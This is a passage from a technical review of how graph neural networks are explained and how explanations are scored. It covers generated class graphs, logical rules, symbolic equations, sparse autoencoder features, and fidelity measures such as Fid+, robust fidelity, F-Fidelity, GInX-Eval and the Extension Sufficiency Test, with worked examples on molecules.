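They tested the correction with four self-explaining networks on four datasets. It improved how well the scores ranked the expected edges in all 16 cases, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and added 4–6% to the computation. Averaging the explanations of five separately trained networks adds about 400%, but combining the two methods worked better than averaging alone. The effect on faithfulness was mixed. For GAT on the Mutagenicity dataset, the ranking improved but the sufficiency score worsened from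 0.4% to 1.2%.

Consistency also fails to rule out encoded labels. Suppose the network with green and violet nodes is run a second time with only the green node left. With no red or blue nodes, #red ≥ #blue still holds, so the extractor selects the green node again, and the explanation is perfectly consistent but completely unfaithful. Self-Denoising could not repair it even if the score did change, because it only lowers scores and the red and blue nodes already have the lowest ones.

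## Patterns, rules and equations that describe a whole model

Researchers can detect a code like the one with green and violet nodes only by comparing explanations across many graphs. Model-level explanations describe the whole network with a typical graph for each class, a logical rule or an equation. Researchers can check some parts of these descriptions by running the network, but other parts are their own interpretation.

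### Generating a typical graph

One way to describe a class is to build a graph that the network assigns to it with the highest possible probability. XGNN, from Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, looks for

$$G^* = \arg\max_G P\big(f(G) = c\big).$$

An edge is either present or absent, so gradient methods cannot adjust the graph directly. XGNN therefore uses reinforcement learning to train a second network that builds the graph one edge at a time. Each step joins two existing atoms or attaches a new one. The reward grows with the probability that the explained model assigns to the target class, both for the unfinished graph and for ten ways of completing it. Breaking a chemical rule, such as giving an atom too many bonds, lowers the reward.

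For a GCN trained on MUTAG, the graphs that XGNN generated for the mutagenic class contained carbon rings and nitro groups, and many of those for the nonmutagenic class contained chlorine. With other starting atoms, XGNN also built graphs with chlorine that the network classed as mutagenic. The probability that the network assigns to each generated graph is a fact about the network, but it would be wrong to infer from the nonmutagenic graphs that the network treats chlorine as a sign that a molecule is harmless.

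A graph with a very high score may also be unlike any real molecule. GNNInterpreter, from Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, adds a second term to counter this:

$$\max_G\; \phi_c(G) + \mu \cos\big(\psi(G),\, \bar\psi_c\big)$$

Here $\phi_c$ is the class score before the softmax, $\psi(G)$ is the network's vector for the whole graph, and $\bar\psi_c$ is the average of these vectors over the training graphs of the class. The method gives every possible edge a probability and adjusts the probabilities by gradient ascent. This took 12 seconds per class on MUTAG, compared with 128 seconds for XGNN. Without the second term, the graph for the mutagenic class scored higher but contained no nitro group. A successor, *GIN-Graph* (2025), adds rules and a score for selecting valid graphs.

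Wang and Shen went further than most by testing their interpretations on the network. One of their networks classified colored motifs correctly in 99.6% of test graphs, but the graph generated for a motif called House-X did not match the motif. From the generated graph, they guessed which neighbors the network uses to recognize House-X, built eight wrong motifs that fit the guess, and attached each to 5,000 graphs. The network classified 55% to 88% of these graphs as House-X. For another motif, the network misclassified about 60% of the graphs with six of the seven wrong versions, but only 2 of 5,000 with the seventh, so the guess about that motif was incomplete.

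Their graph for the mutagenic class contained five nitro groups. To test whether the network responds to the number of these groups, they attached between zero and five of them to random graphs, 1,000 for each number:

| Nitro groups | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as mutagenic | 1.6% | 3.5% | 8.3% | 24.2% | 60.4% | 92.9% |

Nitro groups clearly raise the predicted mutagenicity. Without them, the network defaults to "nonmutagenic", which explains why the graph generated for that class showed no special pattern. But five nitro groups have 15 atoms, and the average MUTAG molecule has only 18. Either the network also uses something else to recognize typical mutagens, or it responds differently to nitro groups in real molecules than in random graphs.

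### Logical formulas from many explanations

A typical graph does not show whether a class has alternatives. For the OR network, a generator may return a graph with *a*, *b* or both set to 1. GLGExplainer, from Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, can express alternatives because it describes a class with a logical formula. It works in four steps:

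1. PGExplainer scores the edges of every graph, and a cutoff leaves one or more separate pieces.
2. A small GNN converts each piece into a vector and matches it to one of a few learned prototypes. Each prototype represents a concept, such as "house".
3. The method records which concepts occur in each graph.
4. A logic network learns to reproduce the original network's predictions from these records, and its truth table gives the formula.

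In one test, graphs could contain any combination of three motifs (a house, a grid or a wheel), and class 1 consisted of graphs with exactly two of them. The formula also assigned graphs with all three to class 1. This reflected an error by the network, which had misclassified every training graph with all three motifs.

The logic network agreed with the GNN on 96% of held-out graphs in this test, but on only 81% of molecules in the Mutagenicity dataset. The formula for those molecules amounts to "mutagenic if it contains a nitro group", so the GNN must also use something else. Allowing more concepts didn't help. Azzolin and colleagues also chose the cutoff at which PGExplainer's output best matched the known chemical groups, which favored finding the nitro group. As they acknowledge, the formula depends on the quality of PGExplainer's explanations, so it can't include a pattern that PGExplainer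 misses.

### Rules with a guarantee

Rules that match a network's predictions on a test set may not match them on other graphs. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) extracts rules that are sound, meaning that on every possible graph, the network predicts everything that follows from them. However, the network can also make predictions that no extracted rule covers.

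One method checks rules for networks that average the neighbors' vectors and have no negative weights. It is applied to knowledge graphs, in which nodes are people or things and edges are facts about them. Suppose the rule is "anyone who advises someone is an associate professor". The method runs the network on a graph of two nodes, where the first advises the second and neither has any other feature. If the network labels the first node an associate professor, the rule is sound. A single run is enough because extra features can only raise the score when no weight is negative, and a neighbor without features is the worst case for the average.

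Averaging also limits which rules can be sound. The rule "a node with a red neighbor belongs to class 1" still applies after one adds a million colorless neighbors, but by then the red one barely affects the average. The rule can therefore be sound only if the network assigns class 1 to every node that has a neighbor, red or not. Morris and Horrocks prove that, within a broad family of rules that more data can never invalidate, every sound rule reduces to simple ones about the node's own features and the types of edges it has. The proof assumes that a node can have any number of neighbors. A carbon atom has at most four, so a rule about molecules could hold for every real molecule without being sound in this sense.

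To cover predictions that no simple rule explains, they also construct a rule for each individual prediction. It lists all the features and edges within reach of the node and caps the number of neighbors at the number present. Such a rule is always sound, but it does little more than describe the neighborhood. On a dataset about universities, these rules had 25 conditions on average. Trying simple rules first, with at most four conditions each, reduced the average to 11. The simple rules covered all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions, so if these figures are right, the remaining 22 rules must have had hundreds of conditions each.

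The rules revealed faults that were not apparent from accuracy. For example, one network would always label everything a publication, even though such networks were right for 91.5% of test cases on this dataset. Accuracy was 97.1% without the restriction on weights, but the restriction improved accuracy on three standard benchmarks. The restriction would be a serious drawback in chemistry, because no feature of an atom could count against a prediction. The number of possible rules also grows exponentially with the number of features and edge types.

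### From a network to an equation

For a continuous quantity such as acceleration, an equation is more useful than a logical rule. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, obtained equations from GNNs trained on simulated particles:

1. They trained a GNN with one round of message passing between all pairs of particles. Its update function, here called the node function, outputs each particle's acceleration.
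2. During training they restricted the messages, for example by allowing only two numbers per message in two dimensions and three in three.
3. They recorded the message function's inputs and outputs and used a genetic algorithm to search for a matching formula. Of the candidates, they chose the one that reduced the error most for the complexity it added.
4. They replaced the trained functions with formulas and fitted the constants to the data again.

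The restriction gives the messages a physical meaning. Leaving mass aside, a particle's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it, while the node function receives the sum of the messages. If the predictions are right for any number of particles, the node function must convert the sum of the messages into the sum of the forces, so it must be linear. If a message also has as many numbers as a force has components, each number must be a fixed linear combination of those components.

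In one two-dimensional simulation the force fell as 1/*r*, so a neighbor of mass $m_2$ contributes an acceleration proportional to $m_2\Delta x/r^2$ in one direction and $m_2\Delta y/r^2$ in the other. For one number in the message, the search found

$$\phi_1 = \frac{4.59\, m_2 \Delta y - 15.5\, m_2 \Delta x}{r^2},$$

which is such a mixture. Its mean error was 0.47, compared with 2.48 for the next simpler candidate, and the most complex candidate only reduced it to 0.38. The same kind of search found nothing meaningful when Cranmer and colleagues applied it directly to the raw data for all particles. The network makes the problem manageable by splitting it into parts. If two functions each have a billion candidate formulas, searching for them separately means two billion candidates, while searching for both at once means a billion billion.

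The table compares four ways of training on eight simulations with known laws. $R^2$ measures how well the force components account for the messages (1 is perfect).

| Restriction on messages | Laws recovered | $R^2$ | Prediction error, 2D springs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (100 numbers) | 0 of 8 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.047 |
| As many numbers as dimensions | 8 of 8 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.046 |
| 100 numbers, penalty on their size | 6 of 8 | 0.00–1.00 | 0.045 |
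| 100 numbers, penalty for differing from random noise | 4 of 8 | 0.19–0.88 | 1.7 |

The unrestricted network predicted the springs about as well as the best ones, but its messages were almost unrelated to the forces. An accurate network therefore may not contain the law in a readable form. Limiting the messages to the number of dimensions worked every time, but it requires knowing that number in advance. The penalty on size doesn't require this, but it failed on both simulations of charged particles. A network that instead computed the total energy as a sum over particles and pairs recovered the potential for charges.

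Cranmer and colleagues make no general claim about when the method succeeds. The counts also depend on the search program. For example, the paper lists three-dimensional springs with the noise penalty as a failure with one program and a success with another.

They also applied the method where no exact law was known. In a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos (clumps of dark matter), the network had to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is. With the penalty on size, only one of the 100 message numbers remained active. The search led to

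$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3 M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\, r_{ij})^{C_7}},$$

where $M$ is a halo's mass, $r_{ij}$ is the distance between two halos and the $C$s are fitted constants. Its mean error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand, which adds up the mass within a fixed distance. The two are more alike than they look. The fitted exponent $C_7$ is about 20, so a neighbor's contribution falls from roughly 90% to 13% of its full value as the distance increases from 10% below a certain threshold to 10% above it. The new formula thus has a nearly sharp cutoff too.

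Cranmer and colleagues then repeated the procedure without the densest fifth of the halos and found the same form of equation. On the halos used for training, the network had an error of 0.063 and the formula 0.081. On the excluded dense halos, the network's error rose to 0.142, but the formula's rose only to 0.089. The formula is therefore more useful to a cosmologist but less faithful as an explanation of the network, since the two must differ on those halos. Refitting the formula's constants to the data, instead of to the network's outputs, also moves it away from the network. The errors are measured against the simulation, so they don't show how well the formula describes the GNN.

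Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026) extend the use of formulas to chemistry in *Graph Symbolic Distillation*. They report that their method recovers descriptors that experts had defined for bulk materials, molecules and surfaces. Their stated aim is to decode graph data, which is different from describing what a trained network computes.

### Features inside the network

The messages were readable because Cranmer and colleagues restricted them during training. For a network trained without such restrictions, researchers can look for readable features afterward. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few active features. Researchers can interpret a feature by checking what it correlates with. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), for example, compares features from a molecular graph network with properties such as polarity.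 But a feature can correlate with polarity even if later layers don't use the feature. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers must intervene by changing the feature and observing the output.

Such interventions are recent for scientific GNNs. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to steer a graph-based model of fluid flow. It notes that earlier work on sparse autoencoders focused mainly on language and images, and reports no known previous use for targeted interventions in models that stand in for physics simulations.

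*Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) tests interventions on a molecule-generating network with built-in named concepts, such as substructures. For each concept, the test takes 1,000 internal vectors that produce molecules without the substructure, switches the concept on and generates the molecules again. It also switches the concept off for 1,000 vectors that produce molecules with the substructure. An intervention fails if the new molecule is chemically invalid, and the test also measures whether the other concepts stay the same. Switching a single concept can create a combination of concepts that never occurred in training, which is the same problem as with off-distribution graphs, but inside the network. The paper therefore also tries switching to the most similar combination in the training data that has the desired concept.

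The clearest count of features that affect a model's output comes from a chemical language model, which reads molecules as text and is not a GNN. In *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), interventions on 749 of 2,501 active features (about 30%) turned molecules into new, valid ones. This shows that those features affect the output, but not that each one represents the chemical property researchers named it after.

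## Scoring an explanation by changing the graph

Changing a feature inside a network shows whether the output depends on it. Most measures of faithfulness apply the same idea to the input. They remove the part of the graph that the explainer marked, or remove everything else, and record how much the output changes. This works for any trained network and doesn't require knowing the correct explanation, but the score depends on choices that papers often don't state.

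### Fid+ and Fid−

Let $f_c(G)$ be the probability that the network gives to class $c$ for graph $G$, and let $G_S$ be the explanation subgraph. Over $N$ graphs, necessity and sufficiency are

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f_c(G_i) - f_c(G_i \setminus G_{S,i})\big], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f_c(G_i) - f_c(G_{S,i})\big].$$

A good explanation should have a large Fid+, because removing what the network relied on should lower its output, and a small Fid−, because the explanation alone should be enough to preserve the original output.

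Some papers use these names differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) computes Fidelity− by removing edges in order of importance, which is closer to Fid+ above. It computes Fidelity+ by starting from an empty input and adding back the most important features. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses "fidelity" only for the comparison between the whole graph and the explanation. It also lists the probability of sufficiency, which is how often the predicted class stays the same, and the probability of necessity, which is how often it changes.

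Counting changes in the predicted class can give a very different result from comparing probabilities. If removing the explanation lowers a probability from 0.95 to 0.55 but the predicted class stays the same, Fid+ is 0.40 using probabilities and 0 using classes. Papers also differ on whether $c$ is the predicted class or the correct label, and on whether to keep the sign of the difference. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) uses absolute differences. If removing an explanation raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.9, the signed score is −0.3, while the absolute score is 0.3 and looks like evidence of necessity.

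The three-atom networks show what the two scores measure. Let *a* = *b* = 1 again, and suppose we remove an atom by setting its value to 0.

| Explanation | AND: Fid+ | AND: Fid− | OR: Fid+ | OR: Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *a* and *b* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *a*, *b* and *c* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under OR, *a* alone is a correct explanation, but its necessity is zero because *b* is still there when *a* is removed. Atom *c*, which has no influence, gets the same score. Combining the two scores doesn't help, because the characterization score in *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) is the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−, which is also 0 for *a* under OR. A low Fid+ can mean that the explanation is wrong or that the molecule contains a second reason for the same prediction.

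Another weakness is that the whole graph gets perfect scores under both rules, as the last row of the table shows, although it explains nothing. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, call this limitation inherent, and their own scores have it too. Fidelity scores are therefore comparable only between explanations of similar size.

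### When the altered graph is unfamiliar

A nitro group has two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, so for MUTAG the explanation subgraph can have two edges. Zheng and colleagues argue the scores are unreliable for such off-distribution graphs.

Amara and colleagues found clear signs of this problem. In one MUTAG example, the network's internal vectors for fragments meant to explain a toxic molecule lay closer to those of nontoxic molecules, and the network classed the fragments as nontoxic. They also scored three artificial explainers by sufficiency. One returned the known pattern, one returned random edges, and one ranked the edges in exactly the wrong order. The explainer with the wrong order scored best by far on a dataset of handwritten digits, and the random one scored best on BA-2Motifs. The known pattern scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on every dataset with a known answer except the one about benzene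 rings.

### Removing a few edges at random

Zheng and colleagues keep the altered graph close to the original by removing only some of the edges. In their robust version of Fid+, each edge of the explanation disappears with probability $\alpha_1$. In the robust version of Fid−, the explanation stays intact and each of the other edges survives with probability $\alpha_2$. If $E_\alpha$ selects each edge with probability α, the scores are

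$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1}^{+} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_c(G) - f_c\big(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(G_S)\big)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2}^{-} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_c(G) - f_c\big(G_S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus G_S)\big)\big].$$

With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ these are the ordinary scores. With $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$ the graph never changes and both scores are 0. The experiments used $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$ and averaged over 50 random draws.

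Zheng and colleagues tested the scores on explanations they made by removing some edges from each graph's known motif and adding others. Fid+ should fall as the explanation moves away from the motif. The table gives the rank correlation between Fid+ and the number of wrong edges. The ideal is −1, and a positive value means that worse explanations tend to score better.

| Network | Dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ |
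|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 |
| GCN | Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| GCN | BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 |
| GCN | MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 |
| GIN | Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| GIN | Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GIN | BA-2Motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| GIN | MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Ordinary Fid+ went in the wrong direction in four of eight cases, and the robust version did so in one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalized poorly on Tree-Grid. It may also not have used the planted grid, in which case the score may have been right and the grid may have been the wrong reference explanation.

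The method assumes that the network still works on slightly changed graphs, even if it fails on heavily changed ones. The supporting proof also assumes that each class has one motif that decides it, which excludes molecules with several possible reasons for a prediction. The three-atom networks show what happens without that second assumption. Here the explanation is *a* and *b* together, and each atom is removed with probability 0.1. Under AND the output falls if at least one atom is removed, so robust Fid+ is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Under OR it falls only if both are removed, so the score is 0.1² = 0.01. Robust Fid+ therefore distinguishes the two rules, which ordinary Fid+ cannot do with this explanation. But the explanation is equally correct under both rules, and its score is 19 times lower under OR only because either atom can replace the other.

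### Training on incomplete graphs

Even a few missing bonds may be too many for some networks. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, therefore make a copy of the network and fine-tune it on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share β of the input. They then apply random partial removal to the copy and never remove more than it saw missing in training. For an input with $n$ elements and an explanation with $s$ of them, the share of the explanation to remove is

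$$\alpha^{+} = \min\big(\alpha^{+}_{\text{orig}},\; \beta n / s\big).$$

One copy serves for all explainers, because the missing parts are random and don't depend on any explanation.

The cap also helps indicate how large an explanation should be. Once it takes effect, enlarging the explanation adds less important elements without increasing the number removed, so Fid+ falls. Zheng and colleagues prove this for an idealized case in which the input has a clear group of most important elements and Shapley values rank them correctly. Fid+ then rises until the explanation is as large as that group and eventually falls. If the cap already applies at that size, Fid+ peaks exactly there.

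Their main experiments covered images, time series and text, but no graphs. On small photographs, they added increasing amounts of noise to Grad-CAM explanations and checked whether Fid+ ranked the noisier ones lower. The ideal correlation is again −1. Ordinary Fid+ scored 0.81, the robust version 0.20 and F-Fidelity −0.60. On text, ordinary fidelity was already almost perfect, so a modified score isn't always necessary. Zheng and colleagues recommend measuring how quickly the network's accuracy falls under random removal, and keeping the simpler score if accuracy stays high.

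F-Fidelity assumes that the fine-tuned copy relies on the same features as the original model. This is doubtful when more than one feature can explain a label. If the original used only one of two toxic groups, random removal during fine-tuning will often delete that group, which pushes the copy to learn the other. The method also assumes that a graph keeps its label when parts of it are removed. If the label depends on whether the graph has more red or blue nodes, removing nodes can change the correct label, and the copy then trains on wrong labels. Azzolin and colleagues raise this objection to a similar training scheme.

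GInX-Eval, the procedure of Amara and colleagues, goes further and fine-tunes the network separately for each explainer. It removes the top 10% of the edges that the explainer marked from every training and test graph, fine-tunes the network on the reduced training graphs and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. It repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on. The score at a removed share *t* is

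$$\mathrm{GInX}(t) = 1 - \mathrm{accuracy}(t),$$

so a high score means that the network could not recover without those edges. Fine-tuning solved the problem it was meant to solve. On a synthetic dataset of houses and grids, removing the edges in exactly the wrong order lowered the accuracy of the original network but not that of the fine-tuned one.

Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and PGExplainer did no better than random edges, while GNNExplainer and GSAT were competitive with both random edges and the known pattern. But random edges did about as well as the known pattern on every dataset except the one about benzene rings. Amara and colleagues explain that a random selection includes a few of the informative edges, and that removing those few is enough to change the prediction because the edges are strongly correlated. If so, the score can hardly distinguish a good explanation from a random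 one on most of these datasets, and doing no better than random edges is weaker evidence against an explainer than it seems.

More fundamentally, GInX-Eval measures what a network could learn from the remaining edges, not what the original network used. Suppose every toxic molecule in a dataset has both a nitro group and a certain side chain, and the network relies only on the side chain. An explainer that marks the side chain is right. But when GInX-Eval removes the side chains and fine-tunes the network, the network learns to use the nitro group instead, so accuracy recovers and the correct explanation gets a low score.

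The *F-Fidelity* paper points out that removing edges according to an explanation can also leak the label. An explainer might mark a green node in every graph of class 0 and a violet node in every graph of class 1. After removal, the network can predict the class just from which color is missing. Amara and colleagues recommend their procedure for validating other measures, not for routine use, because it requires fine-tuning at every level of removal.

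### Testing on different kinds of graphs

In February 2026, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proposed a score that doesn't remove anything. They reduce an explainer's output to its most common connected subgraph and mark every occurrence of that subgraph in the positive training graphs. They then train a new network with a penalty on its gradients at all unmarked nodes, which discourages it from using them. Finally, they test it on graphs that differ from the training graphs, such as heavier molecules. The Explanation-Generalization Score of explainer *E* is the relative gain over a network trained without the penalty:

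$$\mathrm{EGS}(E) = \frac{\mathrm{Perf}(\text{guided by } E) - \mathrm{Perf}(\text{unguided})}{\mathrm{Perf}(\text{unguided})} \times 100\%$$

The score assumes that some subgraph causes the label and that its relation to the label is the same for all kinds of graphs. If so, guiding a model toward that subgraph should help on new graphs, while guiding it toward a shortcut should not.

Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 networks to test this. When they used the known pattern as the explanation for a GAT, the score was positive in all 32 cases they tabulated, ranging from 0.01% to 10.6%. However, each figure is the best result over the other groups of test graphs, which makes a positive score more likely. With a GIN, the known pattern lowered performance on two groups of molecules from a dataset about fluoride and carbonyl groups. Most explainers got positive scores on a set of 4,592 molecules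 labeled for mutagenicity, but input times gradient got a negative score on two of four groups. On graphs with planted triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero because the most common subgraph was a path of three nodes. Such paths occur throughout the graphs, so no nodes were left unmarked and the penalty had no effect.

Even if it works as intended, this score doesn't measure faithfulness. An explainer that correctly shows that a network relies on a shortcut should get a low score, while one that marks the true cause without using the network should get a high one.

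### Why the scores disagree

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that most of these scores fit one formula:

$$\mathrm{score}(G_S) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p}\big[\, d\big(f(G),\, f(G')\big)\big]$$

Here $d$ measures how much the output changes, and $p$ is the distribution from which the altered graphs $G'$ are drawn. These graphs differ from the original only outside the explanation when the score tests sufficiency, and only inside it when the score tests necessity. Ordinary Fid− deletes everything outside the explanation, robust Fid− deletes random edges there, and other scores set the features there to zero or replace that part of the graph with the corresponding part of another graph.

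They prove that, for a suitable network and graph, the same explanation can get scores at opposite ends of the scale under two choices of $p$. The choice can also change how methods rank. On a synthetic dataset, GSAT's explanations had lower sufficiency than those of a competitor, LECI, when the altered graphs included swaps (78 against 81, where higher is better), but higher sufficiency when they involved only random deletions (84 against 82). These gaps are about the size of the variation between training runs, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the proof.

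Some scores are also unaffected by obvious faults, such as irrelevant edges in an explanation. For a one-layer network with its output at *a* in the chain *a*–*b*–*c*, only the edge *a*–*b* matters. A perfect explanation contains just this edge, while a padded one also contains *b*–*c*. Deleting either explanation has the same effect on the output at *a*, so both get the same Fid+. They also get the same robust Fid+, because the chance of losing *a*–*b* is the same however many other edges the explanation contains.

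Azzolin and colleagues fix this by deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation. Deleting one edge always removes *a*–*b* from the perfect explanation but removes it from the padded one only half the time. They set the number in proportion to the average graph size in the dataset. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, their score fell from 54 to 34, while robust Fid+ rose slightly from 18 to 21.

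A perfect score is not always desirable. An explanation is strictly faithful if no change to the rest of the graph affects the output and every change to the explanation does. Some networks are injective, meaning that they never give two different inputs the same internal result. Xu and colleagues designed the GIN to have this property. In an injective network, every node within reach affects the output at least slightly. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the only strictly faithful explanation of such a network's prediction for a whole graph is the whole graph. For a single node, it is everything within as many steps as the network has layers. These explanations are the same whatever the trained weights are, so they reveal nothing about what the network learned. A useful explanation of such a network has to ignore effects below some threshold, which someone has to choose.

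The result doesn't apply to self-explaining networks whose classifier receives only the explanation. Small explanations can be strictly faithful in these networks, but this is difficult to achieve. Azzolin and colleagues forced the extractors of existing designs to give unselected edges a score of exactly zero. This raised the combined faithfulness of one design, RAGE, from 33 to 46 on BBBP, but it reduced the accuracy of another, GSAT, from 92% to 53% on a synthetic dataset.

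### Deleting an edge or silencing it

Removing an edge can mean deleting it from the graph or only silencing its message. This choice changes the scores from integrated gradients, and Di Mauro and colleagues showed in November 2026 that it also changes fidelity scores. In their example, a node averages the messages from three neighbors. Removing two of the edges leaves the remaining message with a coefficient of 1 under deletion and ⅓ under silencing. If all three messages equal 1 and the output is their average, deletion leaves the output at 1, so Fid+ is 0, while silencing lowers the output to ⅓, so Fid+ is ⅔.

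Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations give the same result if a message of zero doesn't affect the aggregate and the coefficients don't depend on which edges exist. A GIN meets both conditions, but GCNs and attention networks don't meet the second.

Explanation methods, like evaluations, can either delete edges or silence them. Di Mauro and colleagues used integrated gradients to build two rankings of edges, one based on deletion and the other on silencing. They scored each ranking by both deletion and silencing, removing up to half of the edges in ranked order and measuring how far the class score fell. They trained 40 networks for each combination of dataset and network type.

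In all nine combinations with a GIN, deletion and silencing gave the same scores to within 0.00001. For GCNs and GATv2s, the result of comparing the two rankings depended on the scoring method in 10 of 11 combinations. In nine of these, each ranking beat the other when scored by the method used to build it. An explainer can therefore win a benchmark by defining removal the same way the benchmark does, without describing the network better. For example, a common software version of GNNExplainer silences messages, so a benchmark that deletes edges tests it on a kind of removal it wasn't designed for.

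Smaller choices also mattered. Software usually stores an undirected bond as two directed edges, one for each direction of the messages. A GCN on BA-2Motifs, the combination that had shown no clear effect, did show one when Di Mauro and colleagues removed both edges together, and also when they measured the probability instead of the class score before the softmax. They don't claim that deletion or silencing is correct in general. Deletion suits questions about the molecule, such as what would happen without this bond, while silencing suits questions about the computation, such as whether the network used this message.

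### Explanations known to be wrong

Researchers have usually validated fidelity scores by checking whether they agree with a planted pattern or fall as noise increases. Neither test shows whether a score can expose an explanation that has nothing to do with the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues therefore built such explanations in their paper proving that self-explaining networks can hide the label in irrelevant nodes. They chose uninformative nodes, such as background pixels for digits and punctuation for sentences, and added a term to the training loss that pushed the networks' scores for those nodes toward 1 and for all others toward 0. The networks learned to mark the chosen nodes while staying nearly as accurate or becoming more accurate. On MUTAG, GSAT's accuracy fell only from 80.6% to 79.6%.

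A good test should reject these explanations. For sufficiency, Azzolin and colleagues rejected an explanation if any permitted change to the rest of the graph changed the predicted class. For necessity, they rejected it if any permitted change to the explanation left the predicted class unchanged. They tried up to 50 altered graphs per explanation. The table shows the percentage of explanations rejected, as a range across three networks (GSAT, DIR and SMGNN). "Swap" replaces the rest of the graph with that of another graph, and EST is their own test. In the red and blue dataset, the networks learned to mark the green or violet node.

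| Test | Red and blue nodes | Digits | MUTAG | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Fid− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Robust Fid− | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Swap | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

Fid+ did worst on MUTAG, where it accepted about 95% of the worthless explanations. The classifier in these networks reads the label from the marked atom, so removing that atom disrupts the prediction, even though the atom only encodes the label and isn't the reason for the prediction.

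The other failures happen because each test changes the graph in only one way. Suppose a network classes a graph with five red nodes, three blue ones and one green one as 0, and marks the green node as the explanation. Fid− keeps only the green node, which the extractor selects again, so the explanation passes for the same reason it passed the consistency check. Robust Fid− deletes random edges, which doesn't change the number of red and blue nodes, so the explanation passes this test too.

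EST, the Extension Sufficiency Test, considers every graph $G'$ that lies between the explanation and the whole graph:

$$\mathrm{EST}(G_S, G) = \max_{G_S \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G),\, f(G')\big)$$

A low value is good. In the example, one such graph contains the green node, the violet node and the three blue nodes. Blue nodes are now in the majority, so the network changes its prediction to 1 and EST detects that the explanation is unfaithful.

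There are far too many such graphs to try them all, so EST samples them. This partly explains why it caught only about half of the bad explanations on the red and blue dataset. Its detection rate kept rising with more samples, reaching about 65%, while the other tests either did not improve or leveled off at about 17%. An explanation that passes EST may therefore still have a counterexample outside the sample.

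A high rejection rate is not enough to show that a test works, because a test that rejects every explanation would score 100%. The swap test beat EST on MUTAG, but in further experiments it wrongly rejected explanations that contained all the relevant information, which EST accepted. EST also rejected only 2% of the explanations that correctly marked the digit, from a normally trained GSAT, but 99.5% of those that marked the background, from an SMGNN.

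EST's results are less clear for molecules. On MUTAG, it rejected 65% of the explanations from a normally trained GSAT. Those explanations may be unfaithful, or the predictions may have changed because the partial molecules that EST feeds to the network are unlike its training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept the risk of rejecting good explanations because they consider it worse to trust a bad one. EST also can't detect when an explanation includes irrelevant parts, because the whole graph always passes. When GSAT marked entire sentences as explanations, EST rejected none of them.

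### What to report with a fidelity score

Di Mauro and colleagues ask authors to state the kind of removal, the output they measured, the target class and the unit they removed. The other results call for a few additions. A reader needs to know:

- whether removal deletes edges or silences messages, and what replaces the features of a removed atom
- whether the unit is an atom, a bond or one direction of a bond
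- whether the score uses the class score, the probability or the predicted class, for the predicted or the correct label, and with or without its sign
- how large the explanations are, and what random subgraphs of the same size score
- how much accuracy the network loses when the same number of random edges disappears
- whether the score belongs to the original network or to a fine-tuned copy
- how much the score varies between training runs and between restarts of the explainer.

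A report should also give necessity and sufficiency separately, since a combined score hides the difference between a wrong explanation and one of several correct ones. With invented numbers, an adequate report for a GCN might read: "Deleting the 5 highest-ranked of 25 bonds, in both directions and with coefficients recomputed, lowered the original network's probability for its predicted class by 0.42 (0.38 to 0.47 over ten training runs). Deleting 5 random bonds lowered it by 0.31." The comparison with random bonds shows that most of the 0.42 may come from damage to the molecule. Without that comparison, the explanation would look much better.

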